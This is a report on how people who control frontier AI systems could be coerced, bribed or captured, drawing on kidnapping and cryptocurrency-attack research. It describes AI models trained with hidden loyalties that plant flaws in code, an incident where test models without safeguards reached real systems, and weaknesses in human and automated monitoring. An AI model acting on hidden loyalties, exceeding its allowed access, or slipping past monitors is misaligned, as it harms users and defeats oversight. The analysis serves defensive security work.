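# Coercion and Capture of People Who Command Powerful AI Systems

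## What it means to command a frontier AI system, and who can

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the computers that run it. Most users can type a request and read the answer, and the company behind the model decides which requests the model will fulfil. A few people can also copy the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards, release it or shut it down. *Privileged command* is the ability to make an AI system, or the organisation running it, do things that ordinary users and staff cannot make it do. A *command holder* is a person who has this ability through their position, ownership or technical access.

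People who command frontier AI systems are attractive targets because someone who cannot build a frontier model or break into the computers that hold one may still be able to threaten, blackmail or bribe a person with access. There is no public record of anyone coercing the leader of an AI company into misusing a model. Most of the evidence about this danger therefore comes from cryptocurrency, banking, espionage, prisons and corporate governance, where the danger is older.

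Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that an early version was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. During such a period, a chief executive can put a model to a new use by telling other people to do it, and they may ask questions. An engineer with the right login can use the same model without telling anyone, though the software checks a password and may keep a log.

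Both of them have access to what is essentially a very large file. A model's *weights* are the numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. *Training* sets those numbers by repeatedly adjusting them until the model's output improves; later rounds shape its conduct, including what it refuses to do. *Safeguards* are those refusals, plus the filters and monitoring that the company adds around the model. Companies also use new models internally for weeks or months before release (roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Delaney and colleagues), so a command holder often has a stronger model than any the public has seen.

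### The kinds of privileged command

Of all the things a coercer could demand, a copy of the model's weights offers the most for the shortest period of control over the person coerced. The people who can make the copy directly are the engineers and administrators of the systems where the model is stored and run; a chief executive would normally have to ask one of them. Whoever receives the copy avoids the cost of developing the model. Sella Nevo, a researcher on AI security, estimated that saving at hundreds of millions of dollars or more in 80,000 Hours' interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, using GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as examples. The developer can't undo the copying or control the copy, and its new owner can train the safety measures out of it. The size of the weights offers some protection. They run to several terabytes, and Anthropic limits how fast data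 can leave its sensitive systems, which makes a large transfer slower and easier to notice, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

A more patient coercer might want to change what the model is trained to do. Researchers and engineers who prepare training data can make such a change, and their managers can order it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. The extreme case is a *hidden loyalty*, a trained-in tendency to serve one party secretly. Insiders have an advantage because the data for the later stages of training comes mostly from private sources, and because they can study the filters before trying to get past them. If somebody notices the change, the company can go back to an earlier saved version of the model. But that would not undo harm the model had already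 done. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that plants flaws in its users' software for nine months before its makers find out, by which time nobody could tell the flawed code from the sound code.

Laboratories also make versions with fewer safeguards, often called *helpful-only* models, because testers need to know what a model can do when nothing holds it back. The circle of people who can use such versions is wider than one might guess:

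- Outside evaluators are in it. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company described models that it had deliberately run without cybersecurity safeguards for testing, and that gained access to real computer systems after a third party misconfigured the test.
- So are contractors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported on an eleven-month gap in those filters.
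- Some government staff have Claude Gov, a version that refuses fewer national-security requests. As of February 2026 Anthropic did not monitor how they used it.

Someone who coerces any of these people could get the model's help with an attack without having a copy of it. The company can cut off access in minutes, but the coercer would keep any information the model had already provided.

The chief executive and the board usually decide on releases and shutdowns, and operations staff carry them out. In August 2026 Anthropic had no plans to release a more powerful model known as Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Someone who controlled whoever makes the final decision could reverse a decision to hold a model back, or shut down a service on the day its customers most needed it. A company can restart a service or withdraw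 a model that runs only on its own machines, but it cannot withdraw weights that it has published for anyone to download.

The power to appoint and dismiss the people who make these decisions is slower to use. It belongs to boards and shareholders, and in some companies to a founder whose shares carry extra votes. It would be of little use to a kidnapper who has only a few hours. Over several years, though, it could give someone every other kind of command, because a director can help replace an executive who would refuse an improper order with one who would obey it. A later vote can reverse the change, unless the people entitled to vote have also been replaced.

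Public officials can command a model without working for the company. In 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the American government issued a directive restricting access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that Anthropic suspended access for all its customers because complying selectively was so awkward. Nothing suggests that anyone had coerced the officials. But a coercer who controlled such an official could command the company through a legal order, which would give its staff a reason to comply and little reason for suspicion. Courts or later officials can lift an order, but if it had required the company to hand over a model, lifting it would not retrieve the copy.

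How long a coercer must control someone depends on which of these powers he wants. An hour may be enough to copy weights or extract dangerous instructions, and the loss is permanent. Appointments and changes to training benefit him only if he keeps control of the person, and an organisation that discovers this control can reverse at least part of the damage.

### Authority and technical reach

A person can command a frontier AI system through formal authority, which is the right to give orders that others will follow, or through technical reach, which is the ability to carry out an action oneself with one's own credentials. Banerjee and Aarne describe how different people in a laboratory hold these two kinds of power. Senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the reviews that might catch them. Junior researchers and engineers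 work directly with the training systems, the data and the weights, and their actions attract less notice than an executive's.

A gang that wants a copy of the weights may well do better to threaten a junior administrator who looks after the storage systems than the chief executive. The chief executive would have to ask somebody for the weights. That person may want a reason for such an odd request, and everyone involved will remember it. The administrator handles those files as part of the job, so may not need to ask anyone, and is also unlikely to have bodyguards.

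The few known cases support this as far as access goes, though none of the accounts mentions coercion. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) includes a press report that an intern sabotaged a model's training by tampering with code, and warns that information about the incident is limited. In April 2026, according to Constantin, a few contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key to Anthropic's systems and used Mythos Preview. Their low rank did not stop them from using one of the most closely held models in the world, but they took no weights and so never possessed the model itself.

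Many of the usual defences do not stop a coerced employee. Anthropic requires physical security keys, accepts logins only from approved devices, makes privileged staff log in again every hour, and rejects sensitive operations from outside approved networks. These measures help against a thief with a stolen password, but a coerced administrator at the usual desk, with the usual laptop and key, passes every check. The remaining defences are the limit on outgoing data, monitoring, and a rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights.

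Anthropic acknowledged this gap in February 2026. It said its protections were not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", and that defending against them would take more security investment than it had yet achieved. Its definition of the term covers any insider, regardless of skill or motive, who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A loyal engineer whose family has been threatened would therefore count.

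An administrator still controls only particular systems, and lacks the power to suspend the second-approver rule or dismiss the colleague who insists on it. A chief executive may be able to do both. The person whose coercion or capture would most endanger an organisation is therefore someone with both rank and credentials, such as a technical founder who never gave up administrator rights.

It is also hard to tell in advance who would give in to coercion. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, because ordinary background checks cannot identify vulnerability to blackmail or coercion. The standard advice, from the research institute RAND and others, is to cut the number of people with access. That leaves fewer people to threaten, but unless an action also requires several of them at once,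 each remaining person is as useful to a coercer as before and easier to identify.

### Coercion, bribery and capture

*Coercion* means getting someone to act by threatening harm to them or to people they care about. Blackmail is a form of coercion in which the threatened harm is usually exposure. *Bribery* means getting someone to act by offering a benefit. *Capture* is a lasting state in which a command holder serves an outside party while seeming to act freely, and either coercion or bribery can lead to it. An engineer who hands over a file at gunpoint has been coerced, but the coercion may end the same day. If an engineer accepts money for a small favour and then learns that the payer kept proof, the engineer may be captured for years because the payer can threaten to reveal it.

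Theft by hacking is different because it needs no cooperation from anyone. The attacker gets in through a software flaw or with a stolen password, and the password's owner may never know. Official definitions of insider risk draw the line differently. The American definition, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), covers anyone who uses authorised access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes an employee whom an outsider has tricked. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. A coerced employee behaves in such ways but hardly betrays trust in the usual sense. The difference matters in practice because a search for disloyal staff will miss loyal employees who could be coerced through threats to their children.

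A leader's own abuse of power is different again, since no outsider is behind it. Staff told to lift a safeguard may not be able to tell whether the leader is acting out of ambition or under threat, so a rule that stops an ambitious leader will often stop a coerced one too. But a leader who wants to abuse power will try to get around the rule, while a coerced leader may hope it holds.

### When AI workers replace human cooperation

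So far, coercing or capturing a chief executive has been of limited use because the executive needs other people's help. That need may not last. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize power.

Davidson and his co-authors start from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, and this spreads power even when the ruler doesn't want it to. Throughout history, people who refuse unethical or illegal orders have been a crucial check. AI systems that outperform human experts could do the work of those people, and developers could build them to obey one person. They give the example of an AI company that trains a system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some of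 the engineers ask for further ethical limits, but management refuses, citing productivity. The system will then comply with instructions that are unethical but legal, including ones that prepare for something worse.

The paper does not treat this as inevitable. It predicts that developers will face pressure to make AI systems follow the law and ordinary ethical norms, and its argument concerns systems far more capable than those that existed when it was written in April 2025. It focuses mostly on leaders who want power for themselves, but the same mechanism would work for a leader carrying out someone else's wishes, because whoever controls the one person a workforce obeys also controls the workforce.

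As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose an improper order needs the help of ten employees, each of whom has an independent 80 per cent chance of complying. The chance that all ten comply is about 11 per cent, though the true figure would probably be higher because real people take their cue from colleagues. If nine of the ten are replaced with copies of a model that always obeys, the chance rises to 80 per cent. If the tenth is replaced too, the only resistance left is the command holder's own. The copies don't make separate judgments, because they all share the disposition the model's makers gave it, so a model that reliably refused such orders would sharply lower the odds instead.

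The argument is weaker in cases of violence, because replacing a staff with obedient AI takes months and a kidnapper has only hours or days. A kidnapper benefits from the replacement only if the company has already made it for its own reasons. A captured executive could push for it over years and defend each step as a way to save money.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has the most detailed published figures on how far this replacement has gone. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company's model Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. On the scale Anthropic used, which it borrowed from the research group Epoch AI, leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while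 a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

These are estimates from a single company, and Claude had a large part in making them. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how each kind of work was done, and had a separate Claude model assign the grades. Outsiders have little to check the estimates against because almost everything they know about automation in the laboratories comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures, as the Georgetown research centre CSET pointed out in *When AI Builds AI*. There is little doubt, though, that AI is doing more of the work. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products, though the company did not think AI had yet doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic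 Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

People still review some of the work, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described human code review as the new bottleneck at Anthropic. But people who approve a step don't always notice when something is wrong with it. In February Anthropic found that most employees who used its coding agent let it change code without asking them. When staff did review its commands, they seemed likely to miss harmful ones with even a simple disguise, probably because almost every command they saw was harmless and they had stopped expecting anything else.

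Machines also do much of the monitoring. IT之家 reported that automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of Anthropic's AI agents each week, and that roughly 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, revised on 19 October 2026, sets a target of 1 January 2027 for keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. This could expose a coerced engineer, but whether it would expose a coerced chief executive depends on who can switch it off. Davidson and his co-authors therefore ask for security that also holds against senior executives.

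In late 2026, a coerced executive at a leading laboratory would still need other people's help to do most of what a coercer would want, and some of them might refuse. But AI systems are doing a growing share of the research, and the only people who could refuse there are supervisors who already have a lot of work to oversee. Anthropic's roadmap treats it as plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate, or at least dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams.

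## When a threat or a bribe works

Suppose a gang threatens to harm a relative of an administrator at an AI company unless the administrator copies the weights of the company's newest model. The threat is likely to work only if five conditions all hold, and each kind of defence is meant to prevent at least one of them.

1. The administrator can deliver. Limits on access, delays and threshold approval (a rule that several people must consent) attack this condition.
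2. The gang can see whether the administrator has delivered. Any system that lets a person fake compliance attacks it.
3. The administrator believes that the gang can and will do the harm. Guards, or a safe place for the family, make the harm less likely and easier to doubt.
4. Giving in seems likely to end the matter. A person who expects a second demand has less reason to meet the first.
5. Help will not come in time. Alarms and duress signals bring help sooner, and delays give it longer to arrive.

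Making the harm believable is hard because once the administrator has refused, hurting someone gains the gang nothing and adds to its risks. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threatener has to show that he would go ahead even though he would then rather not (Schelling, 1980). The threatener can stake his reputation on it, which suits a gang that kidnaps for a living and needs the next family to believe its threats. He can also begin with a small harm and increase it until the victim gives in.

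The gang also has trouble making a believable promise to stop. In January 1988 kidnappers in Italy seized a young man named Cesare Casella, and that August his family paid them one billion lire. According to *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021), the kidnappers told the family this was a first instalment and demanded two billion more. Casella escaped in January 1990, after 743 days.

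Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise to keep quiet, but neither can make that promise convincing. One way out is for the prisoner to commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, who can then threaten to reveal it. An administrator who copies the weights for the gang unintentionally gives it the same kind of leverage, so a single demand can turn into capture.

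Some demands are easier for the gang to check than others. It can test a copy of the weights by running the model, but it would find it much harder to tell whether an engineer had altered the training data. People who design voting systems try to create this kind of doubt on purpose. *Preventing Coercion in E-Voting* defines *coercion-resistance* as a voter's ability to always vote as they intend while appearing to obey the coercer fully, even if the coercer is in contact with them before, during and after the vote. A coercer may still get round this by looking at the result. In Schelling's example, a politician pays a bribed voter only if the election is won. Someone who wanted a model to favour him could likewise wait and test the finished model.

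### People who cannot comply

Schelling argued that weakness can protect people from threats. There is little point in threatening a bank clerk who can't open the vault before the time lock releases it. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and lock system. Many universities did not let instructors change a grade once they had recorded it, so students had little to gain by pressuring them afterwards. The secret ballot protects voters from coercion because they can't prove how they voted, which also makes it harder for them to sell their votes.

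The same measures often work against bribes. Schelling notes that assigning watchmen in random pairs limits their chances to take bribes and also protects them from threats. A coerced administrator might press a hidden alarm button, but alarms don't protect against bribery because a bribed administrator doesn't want help and would not press the button.

An AI company has a reason to take some powers away from its leaders, because doing so makes them less useful targets for coercion. If a chief executive can't release the model weights without someone else's approval, criminals have less reason to kidnap that executive. The chief executive may still see such a rule as a sign of distrust or a nuisance.

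This protection works only if the coercer believes that the victim can't comply. Otherwise, Schelling points out, he may commit himself to the threat anyway, and then he gets nothing and the victim still suffers. He must be convinced before he makes the threat, which is why the truck needed a sign as well as a lock.

AI companies can also publicize that employees can't act alone, as Anthropic does with its published second-approver rule. But a coercer who also reads what the company says about sophisticated insiders may decide that the right insider could still find a way around the rule. An administrator will probably find it easier than a chief executive would to convince a coercer that they can't comply. Chief executives can change rules, so a coercer may think one who says "I can't" is just unwilling.

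### What a coercer can expect to gain

A simple formula shows how these defences compare. A coercer's expected gain is

sV − C − qL

where s is the chance of getting the prize, V is what the prize is worth to him, C is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance of punishment and L is the penalty, expressed in money. If the result is negative, a coercer who cares only about the average outcome will stay away.

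In this illustrative example, the prize is worth $100 million and the attempt costs $1 million. A criminal faces a 50 per cent chance of a penalty equivalent to losing $20 million, while a state fears no punishment. A delay cuts the coercer's chance of success from 30 per cent to 3 per cent.

| Coercer | Delay | sV | C | qL | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | No | $30m | $1m | $10m | +$19m |
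| Criminal | Yes | $3m | $1m | $10m | −$8m |
| State | No | $30m | $1m | $0 | +$29m |
| State | Yes | $3m | $1m | $0 | +$2m |

With these figures, the delay deters the criminal, who needs better than an 11 per cent chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile, but not the state, which needs only 1 per cent. A delay alone is a weak defence against a government that can hold someone for as long as it likes. The company would have to push the chance of success close to zero, for instance by requiring approval from people whom that government can't reach. Real states do face consequences such as sanctions or a diplomatic quarrel, and a state with better uses for its agents might not bother with a $2 million gain, but it would be unwise to count on that.

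Sella Nevo's estimate of what stolen weights would save a thief suggests that $100 million may be too low a value for the prize. If the prize is worth $500 million to the criminal, the delayed attempt has an expected gain of $4 million, so the same delay is no longer enough. A gang that had to find a buyer would presumably get less.

The coercer also acts on his own estimate of s, which may be wrong. If the true chance is 3 per cent and he thinks it is 30, he expects to gain $19 million and goes ahead with an attempt that will lose him $8 million on average. This example illustrates Schelling's limit. The figures don't account for what happens to the hostage.

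Punishment deters less in this example than one might hope. Without a delay, the criminal would still expect to gain $9 million even if he were certain to be caught. Lawmakers could raise the penalty, but that can put victims in more danger. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, studied kidnappings in Italy between 1960 and 2012 and found that hostages died more often after the penalty for kidnapping rose. A kidnapper who already faced a very long sentence had less to lose by killing a witness. The death rate fell again after Italy raised the penalty for murdering a hostage.

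### Bribes backed by threats

A coercer can use both bribes and threats. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models groups that use both to influence public officials. The title means "silver or lead?", or a bribe or a bullet.

A threat reduces the bribe needed because it gives the target something to lose by refusing. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that an administrator would want $2 million to risk copying a file. A briber who can't threaten anyone has to pay the full $2 million. If he can also threaten a harm that the administrator would pay $1.5 million to avoid, $500,000 is enough. He carries out the threat only if the administrator refuses, so he may spend very little on a threat that works.

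In the model, the prospect of punishment also makes public office less attractive, so able people, who presumably have good alternatives, are less likely to enter public life. Dal Bó and his co-authors predict that corruption will be more frequent and politicians less able where threats are easier to make and officials control more resources. *¿Plata o Plomo?* also finds that cheaper bribes can lower the ability of officials once threats are possible, and that giving officials immunity from accusations of corruption can reduce corruption where the courts are weak, because a false accusation is a useful threat there.

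Like politicians, people who run frontier AI systems can usually find other work. If a job with access to model weights puts an employee's family in danger, some of the best candidates may turn it down. Limiting what any one employee can do would make the job safer and the employee a less useful target.

Paying people so well that they have no interest in bribes may lead criminals to threaten them instead. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) found that better-paid Italian politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, but also faced more violence from criminals. It argues that criminals turned to violence because these politicians were less willing to do what the criminals wanted. The study found that higher pay changed how people behaved in office, but did not find that it attracted better people. It therefore supports the idea that bribes and threats can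 replace each other more than it supports the prediction about who takes office. High salaries at AI companies may likewise make engineers harder to bribe but more likely to be threatened.

### Does refusing to pay deter kidnappers?

Kidnappers would presumably stop making demands if their demands were never met. Governments have tried to bring this about by making it hard for families to pay ransoms and by declaring that they will make no concessions themselves. The results have been mixed, and some hostages have suffered because of these policies.

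Italy tried the first way after criminal groups had kidnapped hundreds of people for ransom. The Calabrian mafia, the 'Ndrangheta, was responsible for most of the cases. Magistrates could already freeze the assets of a victim's family, and a law of March 1991 required them to do so. Kidnapping for ransom had largely faded away by the second half of the decade, but the timing alone doesn't show that the law caused the decline.

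But most of the fall came before the law. Barbieri and Mete's database of the kidnappings lists 511 from 1974 to 1984, about 46 a year, and 102 from 1985 to 1994, about ten a year. They think the law "in itself explains little" and give more weight to political pressure on the government and to changes in policing, including harsher prison terms and a readiness to use force. At Luino, the security forces killed four men before they could carry out a kidnapping. The growth of the drugs trade, which offered criminals easier money, also played some part.

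The law also failed to stop the payments. The Independent's *Hostage freed* reported that a businessman was released after 237 days in which his captors cut off part of each ear. They collected five billion lire despite the freeze. Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that ransoms were still paid after 1991, some perhaps from secret state funds. The law was supposed to make families unable to pay, but kidnappers had good reason to doubt that it did.

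The compulsory freeze on the assets of hostages' families may have changed how kidnappers worked. In *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012) assumed that a kidnapper decides each day whether to take the ransom on offer or hold out for more, at the risk that the police will find him or that the hostage will escape or die. They also looked at 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. After the freeze became compulsory, the cases split into two kinds. Some ended within a few days, before the authorities could block the money. Others lasted about 200 days on average, probably because families needed time to collect money secretly from friends.

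Only about one in eight of those cases came after the law, so the pattern rests on fewer than twenty kidnappings. The study also left out the 28 kidnappings in which the hostage died, so it can't show whether the freeze led to more deaths. Detotto (2015) concluded in a later encyclopedia entry, *Ransom Kidnapping*, that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but could also lead to more deaths and longer captivity.

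A company that puts a delay on copying its weights should expect a similar split. Some coercers would switch to demands that an employee can meet in minutes, such as getting dangerous instructions out of a helpful-only model. Others might hold someone captive until the delay runs out.

The United States is the best-known example of the second approach. Since 1973 its government has refused to make concessions to terrorists who hold hostages, though it has generally let families and companies pay ransoms. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) reviewed the evidence for the research institute RAND and found little historical evidence that the policy reduces kidnappings.

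The strongest evidence for refusing concessions comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They compared three groups of countries that differ in how often they make concessions, using a statistical model that allows the rate of kidnapping to shift over time. They estimated that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 per cent more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013. Policies differed less in practice than official statements suggest. By their count, as Jenkins reports it, terrorists won concessions in about 11 per cent of American cases after 2001 and in about 24 per cent of cases from the countries known for conceding.

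Other researchers found no sign that kidnappers avoid people whose governments won't pay. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covered 1,185 Western hostages taken by terrorists, militants and pirates between 2001 and 2016. Americans were the largest group, with 225, and the British were fourth, with 137, although both governments refuse to pay. A 2015 West Point study, which Jenkins also reviews, likewise found little evidence that jihadist groups choose victims by nationality; they seem mostly to take whoever is within reach.

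These findings conflict less than they appear to. Raw counts can't show how many Americans would have been kidnapped under a different policy, and they don't account for how many Americans live and travel in dangerous places. Brandt and his colleagues tried to estimate the policy's effect, but other factors may have influenced their results. For example, Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find. Paying probably does encourage groups that want money to kidnap more people, but a public promise not to pay seems to protect any particular person much less than that would suggest.

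Jenkins gives three reasons why such a promise may fail. Kidnappers may not have heard of it. They may not believe it, and in the 1980s they had good reason not to, because the American government secretly sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing hostages in Lebanon. Or they may not care, because they want publicity or are making demands on someone else. Only the third reason would apply much less to someone who wants a model's weights, because publicity would not get them the weights.

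The harm to hostages is clearer than the benefit to everyone else. Among hostages held by jihadist groups, New America found that 81 per cent of those from the European Union, excluding Britain, went free, compared with 33 per cent of the British and 25 per cent of the Americans. In the West Point study, jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of other Westerners. Policy doesn't explain the whole gap, because these groups were also especially hostile to the United States, which was at war with some of them. But French hostages fared worse after France took a harder line in 2010. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's records came after that change, some during rescue attempts or in revenge for them.

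An AI company that tells its staff never to give in is much like a government that refuses to pay ransoms. It relies on a frightened person to refuse, and the coercer may reasonably bet that this person will give in. A rule that leaves the person unable to comply removes that choice. The hostage studies show what can happen to the victim when a coercer isn't convinced, but they don't measure how well such a rule works.

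Jenkins thinks the most important factor is whether the kidnappers are punished. Kidnapping declines where the police catch them and break up their gangs. In the United States, families have routinely paid ransoms, yet kidnapping stayed uncommon because kidnappers were so likely to go to prison. This is much more encouraging for a company worried about criminals than for one worried about a state.

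A firm refusal can also shift the danger to other people. When Argentina's government refused guerrillas' demands in the 1970s, they targeted business executives instead, because companies were willing to pay. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. After foreign companies withdrew their expatriates, the kidnappers kept taking local employees. If an AI company protects only its chief executive, coercers may target its administrators instead.

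## Kidnapping and violence, and what bodyguards can prevent

People who hold cryptocurrency are the large group most similar to the people who command frontier AI systems, because many of them can hand over something very valuable without anyone else's help. The owner of a bitcoin controls it with a private key, which is essentially a very long password, and anyone who has the key can send the coin anywhere. Criminals who can't break the encryption sometimes use physical force or threats to make someone hand over cryptocurrency or the means of access to it. Cryptocurrency users call this a *wrench attack*, after a web comic in which the cheapest way past a laptop's encryption is to hit its owner with a five-dollar wrench.

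### Attacks on cryptocurrency holders

CertiK, a company that audits blockchain software, counts the attacks it can verify from public information. Its *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026) compares the first half of 2026 with the same months of 2025. The percentages below are shares of each year's worldwide total.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks worldwide | 39 | 52 |
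| In France | 10 (26%) | 33 (63%) |
| Outside France | 29 (74%) | 19 (37%) |
| Home invasions | 1 (3%) | 20 (38%) |
| Kidnappings | 12 (31%) | 16 (31%) |
| Recorded exposure | $10.5m | $124.1m |

The total rose by a third, but all of the increase came from France. Outside France the count fell from 29 to 19.

The French interior ministry, whose count includes cases that CertiK can't verify, recorded 77 incidents in France in the first half of 2026, up 71 per cent from 45 a year earlier. CertiK therefore picked up about 22 per cent of the official French total in 2025 and 43 per cent in 2026. If it had picked up 22 per cent both times, it would have counted about 17 French attacks in 2026, and its worldwide total would have been about 36, slightly lower than the year before. Attacks in France did become much more common, but the worldwide rise may partly reflect a larger share of French cases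 becoming public.

CertiK also recorded a drop during 2026, from 35 attacks in the first quarter to 17 in the second. It suggests that police pressure, better security or late reporting could explain the fall in May and June. French judicial police counted 41 incidents from January to March. If they and the ministry count in the same way, another 36 followed from April to June. That decline would be much smaller than CertiK's, so late reporting looks like a large part of the explanation.

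The money figures need even more care, because "exposure" includes ransom demands that nobody paid and funds that the authorities later froze or recovered. In April 2026, for example, kidnappers in Malaysia demanded 10 million USDT, a digital token worth about a dollar each. The victim's family reportedly paid 3 million, and the authorities recovered 2.46 million. That crime could count as $10 million or about half a million. A single British victim, forced to give up about $24 million, would account for nearly a fifth of the 2026 total. CertiK warns that the total doesn't measure what criminals earned. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells security advice to executives worried about such attacks.

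Break-ins were common years before 2026, although CertiK treats home invasion as that year's defining change. *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) covers 105 attacks found in news reports from December 2014 to October 2023, of which 38 (36 per cent) were burglaries. A few of these were break-ins at company offices, so the category doesn't exactly match CertiK's home invasions. Even so, the unusual figure is probably CertiK's single home invasion in early 2025, not its 20 in 2026. CertiK classifies each attack by the kind of coercion that seems to dominate, which leaves room for judgment.

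To learn how these crimes unfold, Ordekian and her co-authors interviewed ten people, six of whom were victims or had a direct connection to one. They also read 146 news articles and searched 37 online forums, where more than 150 million posts contained only three accounts by victims. The news articles were the richest source. Apart from the burglaries, they described 24 kidnappings, 23 robberies, seven cases in which attackers confined someone without moving them, and six murders.

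The attackers got the coins or the means of access in 70 of the 105 cases and failed in 29, a success rate of 71 per cent excluding the six cases whose outcome is unknown. Attackers typically failed because the wallet was empty, the victim gave them false details, or the victim refused. In two cases the transfer went through a cryptocurrency exchange that held it for 24 hours, which gave the victim time to have it stopped.

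The true success rate could be higher or lower, because victims who lose money often keep quiet and a failed mugging may never reach a newspaper. Interviewees described 11 attacks, and the police heard about only two. Some victims feared that identifying themselves as cryptocurrency owners would invite another attack. News reports also seem to miss attacks by people the victim knew. Friends, relatives or business partners took part in five of the 11 attacks from the interviews, but in only 11 of the 105 from the news.

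In ten interviews, Ordekian and colleagues found no relationship between people's security experience and whether they became victims. The interviews show that experts can become victims, but ten are too few to establish that expertise is useless, especially since half of the interviewees came from an academic security conference.

Attackers also misjudge who has what they want. Many target people who work with cryptocurrency, assuming that they own a lot of it. A gang could make the same mistake about an AI company and seize an employee who has never had access to the weights.

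Brian Jenkins argued that kidnapping declines when the police catch kidnappers, and France is now a test of that idea. As of July 2026, French police had arrested about 200 people that year over kidnappings and extortion linked to cryptocurrency, including several dozen minors. It's too early to say whether the arrests will reduce kidnapping, but the organisers have ways to avoid punishment and can replace a team that goes to prison. According to CertiK, they choose the target and launder the money, while local coordinators recruit young men to carry out the attack for a fixed fee. Some recruits take part because someone has threatened them or their families.

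### Relatives as leverage

A gang can coerce the person who holds the key without reaching them, by threatening a spouse, parent, child, driver or assistant, who is often easier to find and has had less security training. CertiK expects most people to abandon their security rules once they believe someone they love is in immediate danger, even if they would have taken some risks with their own safety. The Record's *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise* (2026) mentions the kidnapping of a mother and child in France in April as an example.

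In the Malaysian case, the kidnappers held a man and asked his family for money. Holding an administrator would not work for stealing model weights, because the administrator's family can't copy them. A gang would need the administrator at work and logged in, so it would have to hold somebody else.

Kidnappers can pressure a victim's colleagues as well as relatives. In January 2025 a gang seized David Balland, a co-founder of the French company Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. *Violent crypto robberies soar* (Roberts, 2025) reports that Ledger's executives received a video of Balland's hand with a finger cut off. Other members of the gang had seized his wife. Investigators paid one bitcoin to gain time, and police happened to stop the car carrying her captors. French commandos freed Balland after two days.

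This case complicates the argument that giving up some powers makes leaders safer. Kidnappers would gain little by threatening a chief executive who can't release the model's weights, but the executive may still be a valuable hostage. They could send their demand to the engineers who do have access, who would then have to decide whether to hand over the weights to save their leader's life. To protect the chief executive, the company would also have to make it hard for the remaining staff to comply.

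*Tiger kidnapping* means taking hostages, often relatives, to force an employee to commit a crime at work. The best-known case is the robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast in December 2004. Opening the vault required two officials. On a Sunday night, gang members reportedly took control of the households of two such officials. The officials went to work on Monday as if nothing had happened, and that evening they let the gang remove about £26.5 million.

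The gang met the bank's two-person requirement by coercing two people. It needed enough members to control two households at once, but £26.5 million easily justified the extra effort. Shared approval offers better protection if a gang can't identify or reach everyone whose consent it needs.

Prosecutors also accused one of the officials of helping the robbers, but a court acquitted him in 2008 after their case collapsed. An employee who obeys kidnappers can look like an accomplice. An engineer at an AI company who expected the same suspicion might hesitate to tell the company what had happened, particularly if the kidnappers still had the hostages.

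### Why a model is harder to hand over than a coin

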